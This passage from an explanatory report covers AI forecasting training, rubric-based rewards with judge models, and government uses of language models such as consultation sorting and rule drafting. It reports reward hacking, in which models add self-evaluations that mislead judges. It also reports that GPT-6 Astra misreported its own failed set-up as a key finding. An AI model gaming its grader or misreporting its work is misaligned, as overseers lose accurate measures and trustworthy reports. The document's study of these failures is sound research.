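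The resulting model has 8 billion parameters. On the test questions it had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about fifteen times larger, although some larger models still picked the right answer more often. Training also made the model's confidence match its accuracy better on unrelated science and general-knowledge questions, so the gain carried over to some extent, as Karpathy hoped gains from practice on checkable tasks would.

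### Overconfidence and the market price

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions. They used 10,000 from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and then added about 100,000 they had generated. The model saw each question once, in date order, because a second pass would have taught it the outcomes.

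At first, training made the model overconfident. For example, it gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Turtel and colleagues traced the problem to a standard step that rescales the rewards for each question so that they always have the same spread. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.9 and the model tries both 0.9 and 1.0. The 1.0 forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so 0.9 scores better on average. After rescaling, the two differences count equally, so 1.0 earns the higher average reward because the event happens nine times in ten. When they removed the rescaling, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39% to 8%.

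They tested the final system on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts per question | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Although the trained model still trailed the market, it made a profit of $52 on $433 in simulated betting, assuming costs of one cent per share. Almost all of the profit came from questions that the market put between 40% and 60%, so the model seems to have had some information that the market price did not reflect. Three of the five researchers worked for the company whose system generated the extra questions.

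Newer projects shorten the wait for outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that writes about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and assigns rewards when the events resolve. Training on past events is faster, but past questions become less useful as newer models learn the answers from their training text. *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, had to regenerate questions in Chandak and colleagues' style from newer articles.

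Small models can also learn to do their own research. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a small open model trained on about 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions scored nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256) at about 5% of the cost. On the usual scale, where lower is better, both did slightly worse than always answering 50%.

### How future information leaks into a test

Researchers usually test forecasters on past events, since a live test can last months or years. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later facts can still reach the model, for example through search engines, even when researchers try to exclude them. One search limited to earlier dates returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

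The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects resolved questions, including one on whether a prime minister will resign before 2030. That question can have resolved by 2026 only if the answer is yes. Similarly, journalists write little about a company after it shuts down, so questions generated from later news will rarely ask about its results, although forecasters at the time would have asked about them.

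Forecasting researchers have addressed some of these warnings. Turtel and colleagues tested only on questions that were due to close before they collected the data, and used another model to flag news that revealed too much. Chandak and colleagues did not use search engines, and found that training on questions with the answers left in made their model worse at forecasting.

Other tests remain in doubt. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent claims, discusses AIA Forecaster, a system that slightly beat superforecasters on past questions. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. Their live test covered only 64 questions, too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's.

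### AI against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* compares them with AI on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In its original 2024 results, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.076, the public's 0.096 and the best model's 0.130 (lower is better).

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which no AI had done before. The institute had earlier expected parity in November.

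In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison between superforecasters and models. The superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone, although they normally discuss and revise them. The newest models answered none of the questions the superforecasters had answered, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable with time.

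Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) supports part of this suspicion. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on *ForecastBench* had scored worse than the market price on market questions, and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median had not reliably beaten it either, so these results do not show that people forecast better than AI systems. But a model's good score on these questions may reflect the bettors' judgment rather than its own.

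Metaculus, a forecasting site, provides a more recent comparison. Each season, ten professional forecasters compete against a team of the ten best bots on new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
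| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far from statistically significant, although the four best individual forecasters were all human. Because the professionals answered the same questions at the same time, this result gives stronger evidence than *ForecastBench* does that AI has nearly caught up. Typical questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, resolve within months.

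### Predicting which studies will replicate

Social scientists could use a similar reward to train models to judge research. A replication shows fairly clearly whether a study's finding holds. In the SCORE project, 151 of 274 claims held up, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). A model that could predict such results would show which studies most need rechecking.

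The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, ran a public competition to test this (*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). Teams received earlier replication results for training, then estimated the chance that each claim in a new set would replicate. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, highest-rated fifth minus lowest-rated fifth |
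|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

In the third round, 61% of the claims that teams rated highest replicated, against 29% of those they rated lowest. These ratings are useful for deciding which studies to repeat first, but too unreliable to replace repeating them. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a Brier score consistently below 0.20 as the standard for practical use. According to the *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, teams may have done worse in the third round because they expected about the same replication rate as before. The rate fell from 55% to 46%, and the claims came from research on health behaviour instead of the SCORE project.

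Each training example here requires a new study, so researchers have hundreds, while a news archive can supply tens of thousands. A claim may also replicate without being causal. For example, one claim in the competition was that young people who expected to have children were less likely to enrol at a four-year college. A second survey could confirm the pattern without showing that the expectation changed anyone's choice.

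### Slow answers and rare events

The training questions that the researchers wrote themselves for *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) resolve within three to seven days. A forecast of whether a pension reform will leave people better off in 2045 can't be checked for two decades, and by then nobody will be using the model that made it. Developers can train on short-range questions and hope that the skill carries over to longer-range ones, but Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually even over the four months of their test.

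Consistency checks don't require waiting for an answer, but they are only a partial substitute because consistent forecasts can still be wrong. One such check is whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. On questions reaching to 2028, Chandak and colleagues' training reduced one measure of inconsistency by 15% overall, but worsened results on this particular check.

Good forecasts of rare events are hard to tell from bad ones, even when the questions resolve quickly. Suppose the true yearly chance of a banking crisis in any one country is 3%. One model always reports 3% and another always reports 1%, a serious underestimate. Their Brier scores would differ on average by only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004. It would take about 1,200 independent cases for that difference to reach twice its standard error, and the cases are not independent, because banking crises tend to strike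 many countries at once.

Unprecedented events have no track record. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

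### What happens if a government adopts a policy

Governments mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how unemployment will change if they introduce a hiring subsidy. Such a forecast can be scored only if the government introduces the subsidy, so developers have fewer examples to train on. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

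Even a perfect conditional forecast may mislead a government about the effects of its policy. Suppose a subsidy always lowers the chance of rising unemployment by 10 percentage points, but governments mostly introduce it in recessions. Unemployment may then still be more likely to rise when the subsidy is introduced than when it isn't, so the forecast could make the subsidy look harmful.

| | Recession (40% likely) | No recession (60% likely) |
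|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the subsidy | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that unemployment rises with the subsidy | 70% | 10% |
| Chance that unemployment rises without it | 80% | 20% |

Unemployment then rises in 61% of the cases with the subsidy and 28% of those without it. A well-trained forecaster would be right to report these numbers, because governments tend to adopt the subsidy in recessions. A minister who took the difference as the subsidy's effect would reject a policy that works.

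Alexander describes a possible way around this. A model could make separate forecasts for recession and no recession, and for every combination of other relevant conditions, then compare the cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for AI. Someone still has to include the right conditions, a difficulty economists also face when they choose a comparison state. Most of the combinations also never occur, so most of the forecasts can't be scored against real outcomes.

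The institute is testing whether AI can make causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what it causes, which is impossible with a real country. Success in the game would be encouraging, but events in real societies have far more causes. Forecasting the results of randomised trials, such as a subsidy given by lottery, would be a more direct test, because the results show a causal effect and come out on a known date. Such trials are rare, so they would supply few training questions.

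Some of the most useful questions also require more than a forecast. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* argues that valuable questions tend to be hard, and that answering them takes work closer to a research project than to the few hours spent on most public forecasts. More time would not resolve questions about values. Events can show whether a higher minimum wage raised pay and how many jobs it eliminated, but not whether the higher pay justified the lost jobs. A model could learn to predict what voters or parliament will decide, but a correct prediction would not show that they decided well.

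## Rubrics and judge models: grading open-ended work

We can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but much of the writing that informs decisions, such as policy memos, has no correct answer to check against. To train models on such work, AI companies have a judge model grade each answer against a rubric. They then use the grades as they use test results when training models on code.

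### How a rubric becomes a reward

In the earlier example, a state subsidised firms for hiring young workers, and youth employment rose 3 points more there than in a neighbouring state. A developer might train a model to write memos on whether to keep the subsidy. The training loop is the same as for code, except that the model writes sixteen memos instead of sixteen programs and the scoring is different.

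1. An expert, or a language model working from an expert's answer, lists what a good memo would contain and gives each item a weight.
2. The judge model reads each memo and marks every criterion as met or not met.
3. A program combines the marks into a single reward.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the formula for step 3:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

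Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the memo meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward. The table applies the formula to two memos.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the subsidy's effect by comparison with another state | 3 | Met | Not met |
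| Works out the cost of each job created | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Discusses a limitation of the analysis | 2 | Met | Met |
| Ends with a clear recommendation | 2 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

Memo A credits the subsidy with all 3 points. If the state has 100,000 young adults and the subsidy cost $60 million, that is 3,000 jobs at $20,000 each. The memo recommends keeping the subsidy. But suppose a new car factory caused 2.4 of the 3 points. The subsidy then created only 600 jobs, at $100,000 each. Memo B mentions the factory, explains that the comparison can't be trusted, and recommends choosing next year's firms by lottery. Training on these rewards would produce more memos like A.

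Adding the criterion "the estimate is right" would not help, because the judge cannot mark it. The developer could let the first two criteria accept a good reason for giving no estimate, but Memo B would then score 1.0 and earn only the same reward as Memo A. A criterion about the factory would separate the two memos, but the rubric's author would have to know about the factory already.

### Training on medical and research questions

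Much of the evidence on rubrics comes from medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst answers scored about a third lower than their average ones. The models also remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

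Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used rubrics to train a small open model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from a reference answer to each. During training, GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers against these criteria. For comparison, the team trained the same model with a judge that gave each answer one overall mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

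The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this comparison on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain may come from the model learning what that judge rewards. Because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, the 7% gain is more reliable evidence that the model's reasoning improved.

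A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark from a judge | 23.9% |
| Overall mark from a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
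| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model did as well as rubrics written by people, which makes the method easy to extend. But the model needed a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubrics did only about as well as showing the judge a reference answer. For a disputed policy question, there may be no reference answer that experts accept, so the 32.0% result is more relevant.

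Each question also needs its own rubric. Generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked worse because they missed what a particular question required. In the best method, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues found this less brittle than adding up fixed weights, though harder to interpret.

A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the model improves. Once all sixteen memos state the cost per job, that criterion no longer separates good memos from bad ones, and the model learns nothing more from it. *DR Tulu* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), addresses this with rubrics that change during training. A language model drafts the first criteria from search results, then compares the trained model's current answers and adds criteria that distinguish the better ones from the worse.

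The resulting 8-billion-parameter model searches the web and writes long reports. Its instructions require it to back every non-trivial claim with a retrieved passage and never to invent a source. It beat other open research agents on four benchmarks of long answers and matched or beat some larger commercial systems. Those benchmarks also rely on judge models, so they can't show whether a report's conclusions were right.

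### Learning to please the judge

Judge models tend to favour long answers, answers that flatter the user, and answers that vouch for their own quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores averages out over many attempts. A bias that adds the same amount to every memo does no harm, because the training algorithm compares each memo with the group's average. Biases that favour some memos over others do cause harm. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to any memo that ends by confirming that it has met every requirement. A memo of quality 0.60 without that sentence scores 0.60, and a memo of quality 0.55 with it scores 0.65. Training then favours the worse memo, and over thousands of rounds the sentence will spread to nearly all of them.

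*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a very similar case, an experiment in which models learned to add long evaluations of their own work, which misled the judge. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its measured reward while doing worse at the real task.

The usual training algorithm may make the problem worse. It typically rescales the rewards in each group of answers to have the same spread, and this step made Turtel and colleagues' forecasting model overconfident. If all the memos in a group of sixteen are equally good, their scores differ only because of bias and noise, and rescaling makes those differences count as much as real differences in quality.

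*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured the effect with two judges. The training judge supplied the rewards on medical and science questions, while a stronger "gold" judge graded the model's answers to other kinds of questions throughout training. The model learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion no longer works every time. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. It raised scores from the gold judge by up to 3% on a hard subset of HealthBench and up to 7% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, and it narrowed the gap between the two judges' scores. The gains are modest, and the gold judge is itself a language model that may share some of the training judge's biases.

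Removing criteria at random can't supply a missing one. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. It notes that models can meet a rubric's criteria as written while the answer as a whole gets worse, as happened with Memo A. A repair might add the criterion "considers other causes of the change in employment", but a model could meet it with a sentence dismissing those causes.

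### Judge models and experts on social science

Judge models match experts fairly well where the criteria are concrete. In OpenAI's *PaperBench*, a 2025 test in which agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers, the best judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts. A judge would get that score if, for every 100 criteria the experts considered met, it passed 83 of them and also passed 17 that the experts considered unmet. An expert can settle a narrow question, such as whether a program computes an average in the way a paper describes, by reading the code.

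Social scientists mostly want to know whether a paper is good. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four small or mid-sized models produce over 29,000 evaluations of 1,220 papers. A thousand of the papers came from 100 ranked economics journals. These had their authors' names removed and were too recent for the models to have seen in training. The models gave steadily lower scores to papers from lower-ranked journals, even within a single subfield such as finance.

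The models were therefore good at recognising the kind of paper that leading journals accept. But journal rank is a poor measure of correctness, since even the top five economics journals accept some papers with grave errors. For the same reason, the fact that the judge in APE's tournament of economics papers favoured articles from leading journals is weak evidence that it can identify correct papers.

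Pataranutaporn and colleagues then attached different names and universities to the same papers. Three of the four models gave higher scores to papers under a well-known economist's name, and all four favoured prominent institutions such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Among 120 AI-written fake papers, Claude's were the most likely to get top marks and the least likely to be recognised as fake.

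Human reviewers have the same bias towards famous names. In a 2022 experiment that Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe, Huber and colleagues invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and an unknown junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior researcher's. An editor can hide names from a model more easily than from a colleague who has already read the draft online, so a judge model could be fairer on this point.

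A more direct test would compare models with experts who have read the same paper. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) designed one in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, using 59 papers from the Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their reports. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro rates each paper on the experts' own scales, such as strength of evidence and rigour of methods, and gives a range for its uncertainty. The model may have seen the published reports in training, so the next planned phase uses papers whose reviews have not yet appeared.

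The largest comparison with experts covers research ideas instead of finished papers. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (James Evans, 2026) reports on 6,749 scientists, including social scientists, who rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own preprints. Judge models agreed only weakly with the scientists. Telling the judge to act as a scientist, or letting it look up related work, made little difference. The generated ideas were weakest in fields with several competing schools of thought, and senior social scientists were the harshest critics.

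The same study also has the most encouraging result on judge models. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading general models by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists about as consistently as human peer reviewers agree with one another. Models can apparently learn expert taste from enough examples. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and preferred likely ideas to novel ones, and a judge that imitates their ratings will reward the same things.

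### Epoch AI's own work, marked by hand

Epoch AI tested AI on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand instead of using judge models. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A score of 100% meant a model's work met every standard Epoch AI would apply to an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with averages of 65%.

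Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Every task still needed a person to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers too low, and 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A judge with the criterion "identifies a key finding" might well have given it credit, since only someone who examined the set-up would know the finding was false.

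Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November, again grading by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but on these tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

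The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem for any training that uses a model as its own judge, because the judge would mark down the examples the model most needs to learn from. A judge from another company might not share the preference, but Claude's success in getting good ratings from other models for fake economics papers suggests that using a different judge may not solve the problem.

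A handful of tasks from one employer can't represent research in general, and Epoch AI graded them by its own taste in charts and articles. Some of the failures may also be short-lived. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude's best average rose by 17 points in under a month. Epoch AI has dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

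### Whether rubrics teach judgment

Rubrics might improve analysis even where the judge can't tell whether the conclusion is right. Many memos are bad because the writer skipped a step. A model trained to look for rival explanations and try several comparison states would find the car factory more often, even though no criterion mentions factories. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is some evidence that such habits carry over to questions with real answers. Developers can also have a program check a memo's arithmetic and a judge grade the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes a study in which combining these two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone.

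The case against begins with the criteria, which depend on what experts already agree on. Physicians can write "tell the patient to chew an aspirin" for a suspected heart attack because large randomised trials showed that aspirin saves lives. The rubric then passes that settled result on to the model. Economists have fewer such results on minimum wages, so a rubric they all accepted would have to leave out most of what they disagree about, just as the historians who wrote questions on China's examinations discarded the contested ones. A rubric from only one school of thought would train the model to argue that school's case.

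Training on rubrics may also make bad analysis harder to spot. Suppose half of all memos are sound, and a discussion of rival explanations appears in 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. A reader who sees such a discussion can be 80% sure the memo is sound. If training puts one in every memo, the reader's confidence should fall to 50%, unless the discussions also make the memos better. Readers' ratings would not show whether the memos had improved, just as people's approval of GPT-4o's moral advice did not show that the advice was right.

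*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that more targeted training might overcome agents' lack of creativity and judgment, and calls for regular tests to see how fast this happens. For causal questions, economists already have a suitable test. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a randomised trial of a job-training programme, replaced its control group with people from ordinary surveys, and checked whether economists' standard methods still recovered the trial's result. Many of the estimates were far off.

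Researchers could give a model the same kind of data before and after rubric training, with the trial's result hidden. If its estimates moved closer to the trials' results, it would have learned something about causes from the rubrics, but if only the judge's scores rose, it would have learned to write like a good economist. Economists have published dozens of such comparisons since LaLonde's, which is enough for a test but far too few for training, and a model may already have learned the results of the famous ones.

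## Government: consultation reviews and drafted rules

Several governments now use language models for some of their reading and writing. British officials use AI to sort public comments on proposed policies. American officials have planned to use it to draft regulations and to pick existing ones to repeal. These uses can save a lot of time, but it's less clear whether they help a government find out what a policy will do.

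### How Consult sorts responses

Before changing a policy, the UK government often publishes its plans and invites anyone to respond. Officials might ask, for example, whether clinics that inject lip fillers should need a licence. The government runs about 600 of these consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator, a team of engineers inside the government, built a tool called Consult to do most of the sorting of responses.

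1. Consult groups similar responses and proposes a long list of themes, such as "unqualified staff injure people" and "licences would cost small clinics too much".
2. The officials running the consultation add, edit or remove themes and approve a final list.
3. A language model reads every response and assigns it one or more of the approved themes.
4. Reviewers check the assignments. They see each response with Consult's themes already ticked, and change the ticks they disagree with.
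5. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials open the original responses.

Teams that do this by hand follow much the same steps, but they usually draw up the themes from only some of the responses.

### How often Consult agrees with people

The Incubator measures agreement with the F1 score, which *PaperBench* also used to compare judge models with experts. Suppose a reviewer assigns the themes "injuries" and "cost" to a response and Consult assigns only "injuries". Consult's one theme is correct, so its precision is 1, but it missed one of the reviewer's two themes, so its recall is 0.5.

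F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2 / (1 + 2) = 0.67

The largest evaluation used a 2025 Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on health and disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions. The Incubator separately scored responses that the department received through a campaign website. The table also includes results from a review of the water industry and a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The Scottish results come from the Incubator's web page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

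| Consultation | Consult against a reviewer | Two people against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | F1 of 0.76 | Not measured |
| DWP, main responses | F1 of 0.816 | F1 of 0.710 |
| DWP, campaign responses, first phase | F1 of about 0.46 and 0.42 | F1 of about 0.48 |
| DWP, campaign responses, second phase | F1 of about 0.86 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 83% agreement | 55% agreement |

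In the DWP result, Consult agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, but the comparison is biased towards Consult because reviewers started from its ticks. A reviewer who pressed "save" without reading would have counted as agreeing with it completely. Reviewers left 73% of its assignments unchanged. They spent longer on longer responses, which suggests that many were reading, but the median check took only 19 seconds.

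The two DWP scores also come from different phases of the evaluation. Policy experts commented on the themes between the phases, and a clearer list of themes makes it easier for readers to agree. On the campaign responses, Consult did slightly worse in the first phase than the two people who sorted the same responses. Its score nearly doubled in the second phase, when a single reviewer checked each response. A better test would have people sort a sample of responses without seeing Consult's ticks.

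Even so, Consult's mistakes seem to have changed the overall results very little. The Incubator ranked the themes in the main DWP responses by how often they came up, once using Consult's assignments and once using the reviewers'. Themes moved half a place on average between the two rankings, and only four of 140 moved more than two places. Reviewers added about three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. It did equally well on responses from people with and without disabilities.

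The savings are large. Think Digital Partners' *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The experts had under two seconds per response, so they can only have checked a sample. At the DWP reviewers' median speed, they would have checked about 4,200 responses in that time, and checking them all would have taken more than 260 hours. Even this partial checking cost more than the computing.

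Other departments have similar tools. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* describes one that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute for its roughly 55 consultations a year. Google, whose models the tool uses, cites the department's estimate that it saves up to £4 million a year.

### Sorting opinions and weighing them

A ranking of themes shows what respondents mentioned most. Suppose 1,200 of 2,000 respondents to a consultation on lip fillers object to the cost of licences, while three are hospital doctors who counted the infections they treated last year. Cost would come top of the dashboard. The doctors' theme would fall below the 5% threshold the Incubator used when it compared rankings, so the comparison would not show whether Consult had missed it. Yet the doctors' numbers may be the best reason to introduce licences, so somebody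 has to find them, check them and decide how much they matter.

Officials can ask a model to flag every response that contains data. They can easily check the responses it flags, but not whether it missed any. Reading a random sample is a good way to check common themes, but it will probably miss rare arguments. If three of 50,000 responses contain a crucial fact and officials read a random 1,000, the chance that they see even one of the three is about 6%.

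Counts are also a poor measure of public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. AI makes this problem worse by making responses easier to write. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, describes a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances in Southern California. The region's air pollution authority received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against the proposal and then rejected it. The comments may not have caused the rejection, but a tool that counts themes would have ranked their arguments near the top.

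### What a regulation must contain

The difference between sorting and weighing is especially important under American law. A federal agency that wants a new regulation, or "rule", usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and then explain its final decision. It needs authority from a law that Congress has passed, and it must disclose the studies and data it relied on. For major rules it also estimates costs and benefits. It must answer every significant comment, even if only one person made it. A court can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

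Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that agencies should not use AI for a task if checking the result takes as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but it is much harder to check a claim that the rule fits every relevant decision. The table applies this distinction to the other parts of a rule.

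| Part of the rule | What people can check quickly | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The law exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the rule is within the best reading of that law |
| Evidence | The cited studies exist and the numbers match | Whether an important study is missing |
| Costs and benefits | The arithmetic | The prediction of what firms and people will do |
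| Answers to comments | Each listed comment has a reply | Whether the list includes every significant comment |

Suppose an agency wants to require automatic brakes on new trucks, at a cost of $500 million a year. It predicts that the brakes will save 50 lives a year and values each at $13 million, so the benefits are $650 million and the rule seems worthwhile. If the brakes save only 30 lives, the benefits are $390 million, which is less than the cost. The arithmetic is easy to check, but nobody can confirm the prediction of 50 lives until the trucks have been on the road for years. Even then, someone has to estimate how many people would have died without the brakes.

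### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. According to one employee, the presenter called much of the explanatory text in the department's rules "word salad". When the presenter gave Gemini a topic, it produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, another employee recalled, lacked the text that would go into the law books.

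The department's chief lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea. He thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write a draft. "We want good enough," he told a meeting, according to notes that ProPublica reviewed, and added that the department was "flooding the zone".

Staff objected that their rules keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. A smaller staff would also do the checking, because the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office. Other officials thought the plan was partly for show, and one technology official called the claim to lead the government in AI rule-writing "a marketing thing".

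Faster drafting would shorten only part of the process. Suppose a rule takes 15 months, with six spent on drafting and the rest on White House review, public comments and the final version. If AI cuts drafting to one month, the rule takes ten months, which is 1.5 times as fast. That gain can disappear if courts strike down more of the quickly drafted rules. If they strike down one in ten of the carefully drafted 15-month rules and the agency starts again each time, each surviving rule takes an average of 15/0.9, or 16.7 months. The ten-month rules are faster on average only if courts strike down fewer than four in ten. This estimate leaves out the time lawsuits take and any harm a bad safety rule does while it is in force.

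By the time of ProPublica's report, the department had used AI to draft one rule, for the Federal Aviation Administration, but had not published it.

### Choosing rules to cut

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led early in Trump's second term, planned to use an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and help eliminate half of them by January 2026. Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* recounts this plan from a *Washington Post* report. DOGE presented a version of the tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. The instructions and slides, later released as HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describe how it works.

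1. The software gives a language model one section of a regulation and the text of the laws that authorise it.
2. The model compares the section with nine criteria and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it.
3. Staff accept or reject each recommendation in a spreadsheet.
4. The software drafts the proposal to repeal the section. After the public has commented, it groups the comments by argument, staff choose the arguments to include, and it drafts the final rule.

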